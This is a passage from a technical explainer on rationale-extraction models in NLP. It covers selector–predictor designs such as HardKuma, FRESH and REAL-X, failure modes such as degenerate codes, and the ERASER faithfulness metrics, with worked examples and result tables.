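These estimates are right on average but can be far off individually. Suppose the selector has only one decision left, whether to keep "enjoyed every minute" or nothing, and it keeps the phrase with probability 0.5. From the table, the true gradient with respect to this probability is 0.0046 − 0.0400 = −0.0354, which is negative because keeping the phrase more often would lower the loss. A sample that includes the phrase gives the estimate 0.0046 / 0.5 = 0.0092, and a sample without it gives −0.0400 / 0.5 = −0.0800. The two average out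 to −0.0354, but the first has the wrong sign, so after sampling the phrase, which is the better choice, the selector would become slightly less likely to keep it again. With 145 words to decide on instead of one phrase, the estimates are much noisier.

### What the beer reviews showed

Lei and colleagues tested the model on reviews from BeerAdvocate, a website whose users separately rate a beer's appearance, smell and palate (how it feels in the mouth). In 994 reviews, annotators had marked which sentences were about which aspect. Precision is the percentage of the model's selected words that fall in sentences about the right aspect.

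| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, highest-scoring words and word pairs | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention, highest-weighted words | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Selector, separate decisions | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Selector, linked decisions | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

All the methods selected similar amounts of text, 13% or 14% for appearance and 7% for the other aspects. In a separate run, the model predicted all the aspects together. Even when it selected few words, its error was close to that of a network that read the full text.

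These are good results for a model that had never seen a human rationale, but precision is a lenient measure here. It counts any selected word in the right sentence as correct, even "the", and does not penalize the selector for evidence it missed. It therefore shows that the selector found the right topic, but not that it found the words that determined the rating.

The researchers also had to prepare the data carefully. People who like a beer's smell tend to like its taste, and the correlation between ratings of two aspects of the same beer averaged 63.5%, so a model could predict the smell rating quite well from remarks about taste. To prevent this, Lei and colleagues trained on reviews in which the ratings diverged, and they left out the taste rating because it was still too closely correlated with the overall rating. The selector did well on data in which remarks about other aspects were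 poor evidence for the rating it had to predict.

They also tried the model on finding similar questions in a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system. Searching with about 12% of a question's words scored 54.6 out of 100, slightly better than the 53.0 for searching with the full body. Much of the text in such posts is irrelevant detail, so dropping it can help.

### Where training breaks down

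The model did much worse on other kinds of text. For the ERASER benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues trained a version of it on all seven datasets, once with labels alone and once with both labels and human highlights. The table shows the overlap between the selected words and the human highlights (token F1), then how well the model predicted the labels.

| Dataset | Overlap, labels alone | Overlap, with human highlights | Prediction, labels alone | Prediction, with human highlights |
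|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0 | 0 | 0.461 | 0.461 |
| BoolQ | 0 | 0 | 0.380 | 0.381 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.322 | 0.285 | 0.920 | 0.914 |
| FEVER | 0 | 0.234 | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| MultiRC | 0 | 0.456 | 0.648 | 0.655 |
| CoS-E | 0 | 0.331 | 0.476 | 0.477 |
| e-SNLI | 0.379 | 0.692 | 0.903 | 0.917 |

When the model was trained on labels alone, its highlights had zero overlap with the human ones on five of the seven datasets. A faithful highlight need not match a human one, but even random selection would hit some of the marked words, so a score of exactly zero suggests that the selector had stopped choosing anything useful. DeYoung and colleagues report that training with REINFORCE degenerated in some cases.

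The prediction scores hardly depend on whether the selected words overlap with the evidence. On FEVER, where the task is to check a claim against a text, the model scored 0.718 while selecting none of the words that people had marked as evidence. It probably relied on the wording of the claim. Anyone who looked only at the prediction score would not have noticed that the selector had failed.

### Replacing the random choices with smoother ones

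Later researchers kept the two-part design but looked for better ways to train it. In *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) replaced the yes-or-no choice for each word with a number that can be exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything in between. The number is drawn from a probability distribution they call HardKuma, which is based on the Kumaraswamy distribution.

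For each word, the selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b, which set the shape of the distribution. The model then draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes:

k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)
t = −0.1 + 1.2k
mask value = t, cut off at 0 and 1

The second line stretches the range slightly beyond 0 and 1, and the cutoff then sets values below 0 to exactly 0 and values above 1 to exactly 1. For example, if a and b are both 0.5, a u of 0.1 gives a mask value of 0, a u of 0.5 gives 0.575, and a u of 0.9 gives 1. With these values of a and b, about 16% of draws produce 0 and 21% produce 1.

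All the randomness is now in u, which does not depend on the network. For a given u, the mask value follows from a and b by a formula, so we can calculate how a small change in either would affect the loss, without using REINFORCE. The probability that a word's mask value is 0 also has a simple formula. The researcher can therefore set a target share of the text, say 10%, and the training procedure will adjust the penalty per selected word until the model selects about that much.

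On the beer reviews, Bastings and colleagues reached a precision of 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate while selecting the same amount of text as before. They also had a model sort single sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. With about 40% of the words, it got 45.8% right, compared with 42.2% for a REINFORCE-trained model and 47.4% for one given every word.

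The drawback is that a highlight either includes a word or leaves it out, while a mask value of 0.575 passes the word to the predictor in weakened form. This can also happen after training, when a value between 0 and 1 is the most likely outcome. Bastings and colleagues count every word with a value above zero as selected, so a highlight drawn this way does not distinguish a word at full strength from one with a value just above zero.

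### Setting a budget for the evidence

A price on every selected word always pushes towards selecting less. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, used a penalty that pulls towards a chosen amount instead. An information bottleneck is a summary that keeps as little as possible about the input while keeping as much as possible about the label. In their version the summary is a selection of whole sentences, and the model minimizes:

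prediction loss + β × Σ KL(selection probability of each sentence, π)

The prediction loss falls as the predictor gives more probability to the right label. π is the share of sentences that the researcher expects to matter, such as 0.2, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With π at 0.2, the penalty for a sentence is zero if its selection probability is 0.2, 0.22 if it is 0 and 1.61 if it is 1, so dropping every sentence is penalized, but less than selecting every sentence.

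Paranjape and colleagues had also found REINFORCE unstable. They used Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to the selector's scores and converts each result to a number between 0 and 1. After training, the model takes the highest-scoring sentences up to the budget.

The penalty kept the selector close to its target. On BoolQ, with a target of 20% of sentences, it selected 22% on average, while a rival model penalized only for exceeding the target selected 4%. The new model's gains in accuracy over the rival were smaller. On FEVER, it scored 84.7, compared with 83.3 for the rival and 89.5 for a model that read the full text. On film reviews, it scored 84.0, compared with 81.8 for the rival and 91.0 for the full-text model. Adding human rationales for a quarter of the training examples raised its score to 88.8 on FEVER, close to the full-text model, but only to 85.4 on film reviews.

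One of this study's baselines also helps explain what went wrong in the ERASER runs. It used a simple penalty on selected sentences, much like the 2016 model's, but with the new training technique. Its overlap with human rationales on FEVER was 0.41, while the REINFORCE-trained model had scored zero. The comparison isn't exact, because this baseline chose whole sentences and always had to return a fixed share of them, so it could not return an empty selection. Still, the result suggests that selecting evidence first was a sound idea and that the training caused the problem.

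### Training the parts separately

After the dispute over attention, Jain and Wallace joined forces with Wiegreffe and Pinter. The result was FRESH, short for Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding, which Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, describe as a simpler variant of the 2016 model. It avoids training the selector and predictor together and works in three stages:

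1. A support model learns the task from full texts. Its only purpose is to give each word an importance score, which can come from attention, gradients or any other method.
2. An extractor turns the scores into a highlight. It keeps either the highest-scoring words or the single passage of a fixed length with the highest total score. This can be a plain rule or a separate trained model.
3. A new classifier learns the task from the highlights alone, and this classifier makes the predictions.

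No stage needs REINFORCE, because each model learns from ordinary examples. The scores in the first stage also do not have to be faithful, so attention weights can be used to identify candidate evidence even though they are questionable as explanations. If they misrepresent the support model, the chosen words may be poor, but the final classifier still sees only those words.

The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, for the best version of each method. All the models used BERT or a closely related model. SST contains single sentences from film reviews, and AGNews contains short news articles sorted by topic.

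| Dataset | Share of text selected | Full text | 2016 model | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| AGNews | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Movie Reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | not reported | 0.94 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

FRESH came within 0.05 of the full-text model on every dataset except SST, where sentences average only 17 words and a 20% highlight is about three words long. FRESH was also more consistent. Over five runs on SST that differed only in their random starting point, its scores with attention ranged from 0.80 to 0.82, compared with 0.47 to 0.84 for the 2016 model. The 2016 model also needed a search over 20 combinations of λ₁ and λ₂ for each dataset.

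The comparison somewhat favors FRESH. Its best score was taken from four versions, while its rivals had two. Jain and colleagues also found that both rivals tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so they forced the selections to the required length at test time, a restriction the rivals' predictors had not been trained under. The switch to BERT may also have hurt HardKuma. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) kept a recurrent network for HardKuma because earlier work had found that it did at least as well as BERT. But none of this explains why the 2016 model's results varied so widely between runs.

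Chrysostomou and Aletras tested whether such models work on unfamiliar text. They trained HardKuma and FRESH on one collection of reviews and tested them on others, for example moving from film reviews to reviews of local businesses. The models performed comparably to models trained on full texts, even though they predict from only a few words.

The basic design has changed little since. In 2025, the selector is typically a pretrained model such as BERT with a small added layer that scores each word, and a second pretrained model predicts from the selected words.

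### What the design guarantees

In a select-then-predict model, the predictor receives only the selected words. If it labels the Spielberg review positive after receiving only "enjoyed every minute", it cannot have read the director's name. We know this without a deletion test, however complicated the predictor is. DeYoung and colleagues therefore treat such models as faithful by design and do not measure their faithfulness, although they note in a footnote that this assumes the selector and predictor are independent.

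The guarantee applies only to text that the mask can hide. In question answering, both Paranjape and colleagues and Jain and colleagues give the predictor the whole question and select only from the accompanying passage. If the predictor can predict the answer from the question alone, the highlighted sentence may have contributed nothing. The mask also has to apply throughout the network. Every layer of a Transformer exchanges information between words, so Paranjape and colleagues apply the mask in all of the predictor's layers.

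The selector, however, reads the whole text. It may drop "Spielberg" and still have chosen "enjoyed every minute" because of that name. When the selector and predictor are trained together, the selector can also learn to signal to the predictor through its choice of words.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH does not readily explain why it selected a particular passage, and that they do not clearly understand how the classifier uses the passage to reach its label. Paranjape and colleagues had a similar difficulty explaining an error by their model. It checked the claim "Unforced labor is a reason for human trafficking" against an encyclopedia article that describes trafficking for the purpose of forced labor, and wrongly concluded that the article supported the claim. The selection shows which sentences the predictor received, but the researchers could only suggest that it had "likely"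 treated "forced" and "unforced" as the same word.

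## Do the selected words show why the model decided as it did?

In a select-then-predict model, we know which words the predictor read, but not how it used them or why the selector chose them. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. An ordinary classifier reads a whole film review and labels it. The selector then passes on the first word of the review if the label is positive, or the first two if it is negative. The predictor learns to recover the label by counting the words.

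For the invented Spielberg review, this model would highlight "The" and predict "positive". The model should be about as accurate as the ordinary classifier, because that classifier makes every decision. The predictor read only "The", so the guarantee holds, but the highlight is useless as an explanation.

### When the highlight becomes a code

In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) use the term "degeneration" for a failure in which the selector and predictor settle on a signal, such as a punctuation mark or a position in the text, that gives away the label without explaining it. The loss function of the 2016 model doesn't prevent this, because it rewards correct predictions and short highlights, and such a signal can produce both.

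They produced an apparent case by training the 2016 model on passages about the appearance of beers. The model selected only "dark-brown/black color" from a positive passage that also mentioned a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". It selected "yellow" and "really cloudy lots" from a negative passage but left out "pretty gross". Most of these passages begin with the beer's color, so the selector could have used some color words to signal a positive label and others to signal a negative one. The model's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full passages. The example is only suggestive, because color can matter to a beer's appearance.

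In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found a clearer case in images of handwritten digits. They trained a selector and a predictor together and let the selector pass on only one of each image's 784 pixels. The predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits. One pixel cannot show a digit's shape, but the selector can signal the digit by choosing a different pixel position for each of the ten.

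They also proved that joint training rewards such codes when the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many input features as labels, and the loss rises with each selected feature. Under these conditions, the best solution selects at most one feature per input. For a two-label text task, the selector would need only two positions, such as the first word and the last. The proof describes the best possible result of training, which real training often doesn't reach. Yu and colleagues also think that codes are less likely when the target is a numerical rating, as in the original beer experiments, because ratings give the selector finer feedback than two labels do.

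### Checking the words left out

A code usually leaves the real evidence outside the highlight. Yu and colleagues therefore added a third player, a second predictor that tries to work out the label from the unselected words. The selector pays a penalty unless this player does clearly worse than the main predictor:

penalty = max(predictor's loss − third player's loss + margin, 0)

Suppose the margin is 0.5. If the selector uses a code and leaves the evidence outside the highlight, both players may predict well, each with a loss of 0.2, and the penalty is 0.5. If the selector moves the evidence into the highlight, the third player has to guess, so its loss rises to about 0.7 and the penalty falls to zero.

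Yu and colleagues made their other change to improve accuracy. An ordinary classifier first reads the full text and gives its predicted label to the selector, which picks words to support that label. They acknowledge that this makes degeneration more likely, because the selector now has a label ready to encode.

The table's first two columns show results for full beer reviews, with 10% of the words selected. Precision is the share of selected words that people had marked as being about appearance. The last two columns show results for review passages about appearance alone, with about eight words selected.

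| Model | Accuracy, full reviews | Precision | Accuracy, appearance passages | Accuracy from unselected words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 model | 82.1% | 86.1% | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| 2016 model with third player | 83.5% | 86.5% | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Label-first selector | 87.1% | 68.4% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Label-first selector with third player | 86.2% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The label-first selector on its own was almost as accurate as a model that read the full reviews (87.6%), but its highlights were much worse, and the words it left out predicted the label nearly as well as the words it chose. Adding the third player fixed most of these problems. A good deal of evidence still remained outside the highlights, since the unselected words gave 73.6% accuracy, compared with 51.3% for a predictor given no words.

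Zheng and colleagues point out that a selector could include all the evidence, leaving none for the third player, and still signal the label by whether it adds the first word or the first two. The predictor could then rely only on the signal. This would be harder to notice because the highlight would look more reasonable than before. The third player can get the selector to include the evidence, which removes much of the need for a code, but it cannot make the predictor use that evidence.

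### Making a case for each label

Another way to discourage codes is to ask for evidence on both sides. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, trained a model to produce one highlight for each possible label. In a positive review of a beer's appearance, the model highlighted "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention" as evidence for "positive" and "really light body like water" as evidence for "negative".

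To learn what counts as evidence for "positive", the method uses a supporter, an imitator and a judge. The supporter selects words from positive reviews. The imitator is trained to select words from negative reviews that look like the supporter's. The judge estimates which of the two made a given selection. Another set of three does the same for "negative".

Suppose that commas appear in 90% of both positive and negative reviews, while "excellent" appears in 20% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. The imitator can select commas as often as the supporter does, so commas don't help the judge tell their selections apart. But the imitator can select "excellent" in only 5% of negative reviews, while the supporter can select it in 20% of positive ones. Training therefore pushes the supporter towards words that are more common in positive reviews.

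Chang and colleagues conclude that their method does not suffer from degeneration. Their proof assumes that a text is an unordered collection of words that occur independently, so it doesn't cover codes based on position or on combinations of words. The same reasoning should apply to some of these codes, since an imitator can also select the first word of a review.

In tests on beer and hotel reviews, the highlights matched human ones better than the 2016 model's did on five of six aspects. The exception was beer aroma, where the highlights had an F1 of 40.1, compared with 57.3 for the 2016 model's. People's highlights for aroma often mixed praise and complaints, and a method that collects evidence for one label at a time misses one or the other. Separate cases for each label would suit the Spielberg review, which describes both a thin plot and a happy viewer. But they don't show how a model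 weighs one case against the other, which a user would need to know to understand the decision.

### Looking for codes in trained models

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a wider class of failures, which they call Trojan explanations. In these, the highlight carries information in a way that its reader would not expect. They give three examples:

- The mask alone reveals the label, for instance through the position or number of the selected words.
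- An arbitrary feature of the selected text reveals it, such as commas for one label and periods for another.
- A lack of evidence for every other label signals the remaining one.

The last of these also appeared in the digit experiments, where one jointly trained model signaled 1 and 7 by selecting few pixels or none.

Jacovi and Goldberg tested for codes in the mask by training a separate classifier to predict a model's decisions from the mask alone, without the words. The table gives the classifier's accuracy. HardKuma and FRESH are the later designs described above. Gaps mark cases where training failed.

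| Dataset | Chance | 2016 model | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentences from film reviews | 50.0% | 59.7% | 62.8% | 52.2% |
| IMDB, full film reviews | 50.0% | 69.1% | – | 54.2% |
| Elec, product reviews | 50.0% | 60.8% | – | 58.4% |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3% | 33.5% | – | 38.9% |
| AGNews | 25.0% | 41.4% | 42.4% | 35.4% |
| 20News, newsgroup posts | 5.0% | – | 9.5% | 11.1% |

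Another test used the number of punctuation marks, capital letters and words in the highlights to predict the model's decision. For the 2016 model on IMDB, these predictions were correct 57.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% when the counts came from the full reviews.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not claim that the results prove the predictor uses the signal, only that "there is no guarantee that it doesn't". A faithful highlight could also produce these results. If people who dislike a film tend to complain at the end of the review, the position of the highlight will reveal the label even when the predictor uses only the words. The chance figures also assume that a model gives every label equally often. A more direct test would move the highlighted words to other positions and check whether the prediction changed.

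FRESH's results show that training the parts separately doesn't rule out a code in the choice of words. FRESH's final classifier learns from highlights chosen with the help of another model that has already learned the task, so the classifier can learn any trace of that model's decision in the highlights.

### Training a predictor that cannot learn the code

Jethani and colleagues propose a stronger separation in a method called REAL-X. They train the predictor on random selections, keeping each feature with a probability of 0.5, and use this predictor to train the selector. The predictor never learns from the selector's masks, so it cannot learn what a particular mask stands for.

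They used the same idea to build an independent evaluator for other selectors. On the single pixels that had given 96.0% accuracy on the digits, the evaluator was 11.4% accurate, close to guessing. REAL-X's selections gave 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% with the evaluator. For a version that differed mainly in training the selector and predictor together, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 56.9%.

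The comparison favors REAL-X because its predictor and the evaluator learn the same way. The evaluator also trains on images with about half the pixels present, so a single pixel is an unfamiliar input. But the evaluator's scores for these two otherwise similar methods differ by about 30 points, which is strong evidence that joint training had produced codes. REAL-X is the only repair that removes the process that creates codes instead of penalizing them afterwards.

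Jethani and colleagues tested the method on images and synthetic data, and it may be harder to apply to text. A predictor trained on reviews with half the words missing at random may predict poorly from one short phrase, and if it were trained on shorter random selections, they would often contain no evidence for the label.

### When the highlight is evidence but not the reason

A selector can also mislead without using a code. Jacovi and Goldberg invent this review as an example: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but has also learned from human highlights, in which people rarely mark a country's name as their reason. It therefore passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which outputs "negative". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the prediction, but the highlight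 doesn't show this.

This is called a dominant selector. The predictor uses "disappointed" in its ordinary sense, so a search for codes would find nothing. The word alone may be weak evidence, since people also write "not disappointed". But if the selector passes it on only after settling on a negative label, the predictor learns to treat it as strong evidence. Someone who saw the highlight would think the model had merely misjudged one word.

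The example is fictional, but Jethani and colleagues measured a related failure. In their synthetic data, one feature determined which of two formulas produced the label. A selector trained jointly with the predictor could use that feature to choose the right formula, then pass on only that formula's inputs. The predictor could infer from the selection which formula to apply. Three such methods included the deciding feature in only 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X always included it. In a hospital, the level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, might determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk. The highlight could then show the scan and omit the troponin result that made it relevant.

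Training on random selections should also help with "disappointed", because the predictor would give the word only the weight it usually deserves. But it would not stop a selector from picking one-sided evidence. If a long review of a book holder mixes praise and complaints, a selector can pass only "nice" to the predictor. Any reasonable predictor will then output "positive", and a user cannot tell whether the complaints affected the decision.

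### Deciding first and selecting afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg respond by changing the order of the steps. In their predict-select-verify design, the predictor first labels the full text. The selector then picks a highlight, and the predictor reads only the highlight to verify that it leads to the same label. The selector cannot influence the decision, because the decision comes first. This order also doesn't reduce accuracy, whereas selecting first increased errors on IMDB by 22% for the 2016 model and 15% for FRESH.

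This design gives up the original guarantee that only the highlighted words could affect the label, and the highlight may not contain the main reason for it. The check is easy to pass. The invented classifier relied mostly on "Spielberg", but it also labels "enjoyed every minute" positive, so that phrase passes. The design removes the dominant selector's control over the label, but it can still present a pleasant phrase in place of the real reason.

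Many highlights will usually pass the check, so the selector needs a way to choose among them. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest explaining why the model chose one label rather than another. In one example, a model labeled a news story about faulty Siemens phones "science and technology" when the right label was "business". Given the story without its headline, the model chose "business". Adding back any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline changed its answer. This helps a developer by identifying words that affected the decision. They give only examples, with no measurements of how well the method works.

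Zheng and colleagues object that running the predictor on a text with missing words may give arbitrary results, because such inputs differ from its training data. Jacovi and Goldberg had partly anticipated this by including randomly highlighted texts when they trained their predictor. This makes incomplete texts less unusual for the model, but it doesn't show that the model processes them the same way as complete texts.

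### Cues that predict the label without explaining it

A highlight can accurately show which words the predictor used even when those words don't describe what it is meant to judge. In beer reviews, for example, praise for the taste can predict the rating for smell, which is why Lei and colleagues chose their training reviews carefully. In *Invariant Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead tried to train a selector to ignore such cues.

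The method needs training data divided into groups, called environments, such as reviews of different brands. A true cause should relate to its effect in the same way in every group, while other correlations may shift. Suppose reviewers praise the smell in half of all reviews. They rate the smell positively 90% of the time when they praise it and 10% of the time when they don't. Suppose also that the summary is favorable in 90% of reviews with a positive smell rating and in 10% of the rest. Praise for the smell and a favorable summary then each predict the rating correctly 90% of the time.

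Now take a brand whose smell is praised in 60% of reviews. Praise still means a 90% chance of a positive rating. But positive ratings have become more common:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

The chance of a positive rating given a favorable summary therefore rises to about 93%:

(0.58 × 0.9) / (0.58 × 0.9 + 0.42 × 0.1) ≈ 0.926

To exploit this difference, two predictors receive the same highlight, and one also receives the environment the text came from. If that extra information improves its predictions, the highlight contains a cue whose relationship to the label varies across environments, and training penalizes the selector.

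Chang and colleagues tested this by adding a comma or a period to film reviews. The added mark matched the label for 90% of reviews in one training group and 70% in the other, but for only 10% and 30% in the test groups. The 2016 model selected the mark in 78% of test reviews and reached 72.3% accuracy, while the invariant model never selected it and reached 87.1%.

On beer reviews with closely correlated ratings, its highlights also matched human ones much better. The table gives F1 for highlights of 20 words.

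| Aspect | 2016 model | With third player | Invariant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 12.3 | 14.5 | 53.5 |
| Aroma | 34.3 | 35.8 | 42.6 |
| Palate | 21.6 | 22.6 | 48.0 |

Chang and colleagues excluded the third player from the punctuation test because it was bound to fail. Training with it penalizes a selector for leaving out anything that predicts the label, and the added punctuation marks did predict the label. A fix for one failure can therefore worsen another. The marks belong in the highlight if the aim is to report everything a model might rely on, but not if the aim is a model that relies on sound evidence.

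The invariant method serves the second aim. It removes a misleading cue only if the cue's relation to the label differs between the groups, so someone has to supply groups where it does. The researchers grouped the beer reviews by how well the ratings of other aspects predicted the target rating.

### Correlations that the selection creates

Clean data does not solve the problem entirely. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that the predictor learns from the selector's choices, which can be biased even if the texts are not. For example, periods may be equally common in positive and negative reviews, but if the selector happens to pick them more often from positive ones, the predictor learns to treat a period as a sign of a positive label. The predictor's success then encourages the selector to pick more periods.

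Liu and colleagues demonstrated the danger with reviews of beer aroma. They trained a selector to pick about 10% of each review without rewarding it for accurate prediction, so its choices were effectively random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so they seem to have contained little sentiment.

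The predictor may have memorized fragments, since the selector in this experiment had no reason to encode the label and the predictor did poorly on new reviews. The full-review predictor was reading inputs unlike any in its training, so 58% may understate the evidence in them. Still, the experiment shows that a predictor can do very well in training on nearly meaningless selections. A selector that learns from such a predictor's success gets little guidance about which words matter.

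Their repair adds an attacker, another selector that picks words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a period means "positive", the attacker can pick a period from a negative review. The predictor is then trained to give each label equal probability on the attacker's selections, which weakens the false association.

The obvious risk is that the attacker will find genuine evidence. It could pick "thin plot" from the positive Spielberg review, and the predictor would learn to ignore a real complaint. Liu and colleagues answer that positive phrases are more common in positive reviews. If a phrase is available in a share P₁ of positive reviews and P₂ of negative ones, the predictor's confidence that it is positive should settle at:

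(P₁ + P₂/2) / (P₁ + P₂)

This is 0.875 for a phrase found in 60% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones. It would still be 0.75 if the phrase were equally common in both. The predictor becomes less confident but still leans the right way.

Adding the attacker to the 2016 model improved F1 against human highlights in all nine comparisons on beer reviews. When the model selected about 10% of the words, F1 rose from 48.8 to 57.8 for appearance, from 63.7 to 66.6 for aroma and from 58.7 to 62.0 for palate. Liu and colleagues ran the text experiments with only one random starting point, so the smaller gains could be partly due to chance.

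Attacks on the unrepaired model succeeded very often. After the repair, they succeeded about half the time, no better than guessing. This is not fully independent evidence, because the repaired predictor was trained against the same attacker. The method makes false associations rarer, but it can find only those that an attacker can copy from one kind of review to another.

### Can anyone understand the selector?

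Zheng and colleagues think such repairs miss the main problem, which is that the selector is itself a neural network nobody understands. They ask what is interpretable about a model if neither of its parts is. To illustrate this, they disguise their hidden classifier, which still labels the whole review, by having the selector pass on the three most positive words if the label is positive and the three most negative if it is negative. A single network could then learn to imitate both together, and the result would look like an ordinary select-then-predict model with sensible highlights.

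None of the repairs that keep the usual order would reliably expose this model. The third player might make it select more words. An attacker would struggle to find strongly positive words in a thoroughly negative review, and a predictor trained on random selections would correctly use the three words as evidence. Predict-select-verify is better in one respect, because the highlight is explicitly offered as support for a decision already made.

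Zheng and colleagues also tested how predictable real selectors are. They replaced one word in a sentence from a film review with a near-synonym, such as "story" with "narrative", and kept only cases where the prediction stayed the same. People judged the sentiment unchanged in 91 of 100 such pairs. The selected words still changed in 33.5% of cases for HardKuma and 22.6% for the 2016 model. With HardKuma, about 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced.

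Graduate students who knew machine learning were then asked to look at ten of a model's decisions and match highlights to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, which is not clearly better than guessing.

This test is demanding, since someone might be unable to tell which of two nearly identical sentences produced a highlight and still have a good idea of what the selector usually picks. An unstable highlight is still a correct record of what the predictor read. The hidden classifier shows that a misleading model is possible, but not that training often produces one. Still, understanding why the model chose "enjoyed every minute" over "thin plot" requires knowing how the selector works, and the students' results suggest that this is hard to learn from examples of its behavior.

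Jacovi and Goldberg agree with Zheng and colleagues that the opaque selector causes the problem, but they disagree about the solution. Zheng and colleagues want selection to come before prediction, with a selector that people can check and that collects evidence for every label without bias. Jacovi and Goldberg think a selector could be relied on to summarize a text this way only if it had no access to the task, and they knew of no such model. It would be hard to build, because without the information that the task concerns opinions about smell, a selector has no basis for choosing those sentences over the rest of the review.

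## What do sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores measure, and can they be trusted?

Most text classifiers read the whole input, so their design doesn't show which words mattered. Researchers usually check highlights for these models with ERASER's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores. In 2026, *Disagreeing Rationales* still used both to evaluate hate-speech classifiers.

### Two subtractions

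Both scores start from the probability that the model gives its predicted label on the full text. DeYoung and colleagues define them as follows:

comprehensiveness = P(label | full text) − P(label | text without the rationale)
sufficiency = P(label | full text) − P(label | rationale alone)

The label is whatever the model predicted on the full text, right or wrong, and it stays the same in all three runs.

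Suppose a neural classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for the invented Spielberg review, and the highlight is "enjoyed every minute" and "happily sit through it again". Without those phrases, the probability falls to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. With only those phrases, the probability is 0.84, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06. Both are good results, because comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low.

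Either score can be negative. If the phrases alone gave 0.95, sufficiency would be −0.05, because the complaint about the plot had been lowering the model's confidence. Kamp and colleagues therefore read sufficiency as a measure of how much the words outside the highlight affect the prediction. When they tested two models on the same human highlights, BERT's scores were positive across tasks, while those of ModernBERT, a newer model of similar size, were negative overall, so the difference came from the models.

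Neither formula penalizes long highlights. A highlight that covers the entire review has a sufficiency of zero, and its comprehensiveness is usually high because deleting it leaves the model with no text. A fair comparison therefore needs highlights of equal length.

### Scores for every word

Many methods rate each word's importance instead of picking a fixed set of words. DeYoung and colleagues first turned these ratings into highlights by keeping as many top-ranked words as people mark on average in the same dataset. Since any single cutoff is arbitrary, they also deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the results.

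In a 200-word review, this means deleting 2, 10, 20, 40 and then 100 words. If the model's probability falls by 0.02, 0.10, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.56, the average drop is 0.28. The published formula also counts a starting step with nothing deleted, which lowers the average to 0.23. The averaged sufficiency score instead keeps only the top words at each step.

The table gives results for three of ERASER's datasets. On each dataset, all the methods explain the same BERT-based model. The gradient method scores a word by how much a tiny change to it affects the output. The random scores are averages over ten runs. AUPRC measures agreement with human highlights.

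| Dataset | Method | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| | Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| | Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| FEVER | Attention | 0.235 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| | Gradient | 0.232 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| | LIME | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
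| | Random | 0.244 | 0.034 | 0.122 |
| e-SNLI | Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| | Gradient | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| | LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| | Random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On film reviews, attention's choice of words agreed best with people's, but deleting the words LIME chose lowered the model's confidence more. The benchmark was designed to measure this gap between plausibility and faithfulness. On FEVER, attention did about as well as random scores on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. On e-SNLI, attention's top words supported the prediction less well than random words did.

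LIME's success is hard to interpret because LIME and the benchmark both rely on running the model on texts with words missing. LIME may have found the words that mattered, or just those whose absence this model handles badly.

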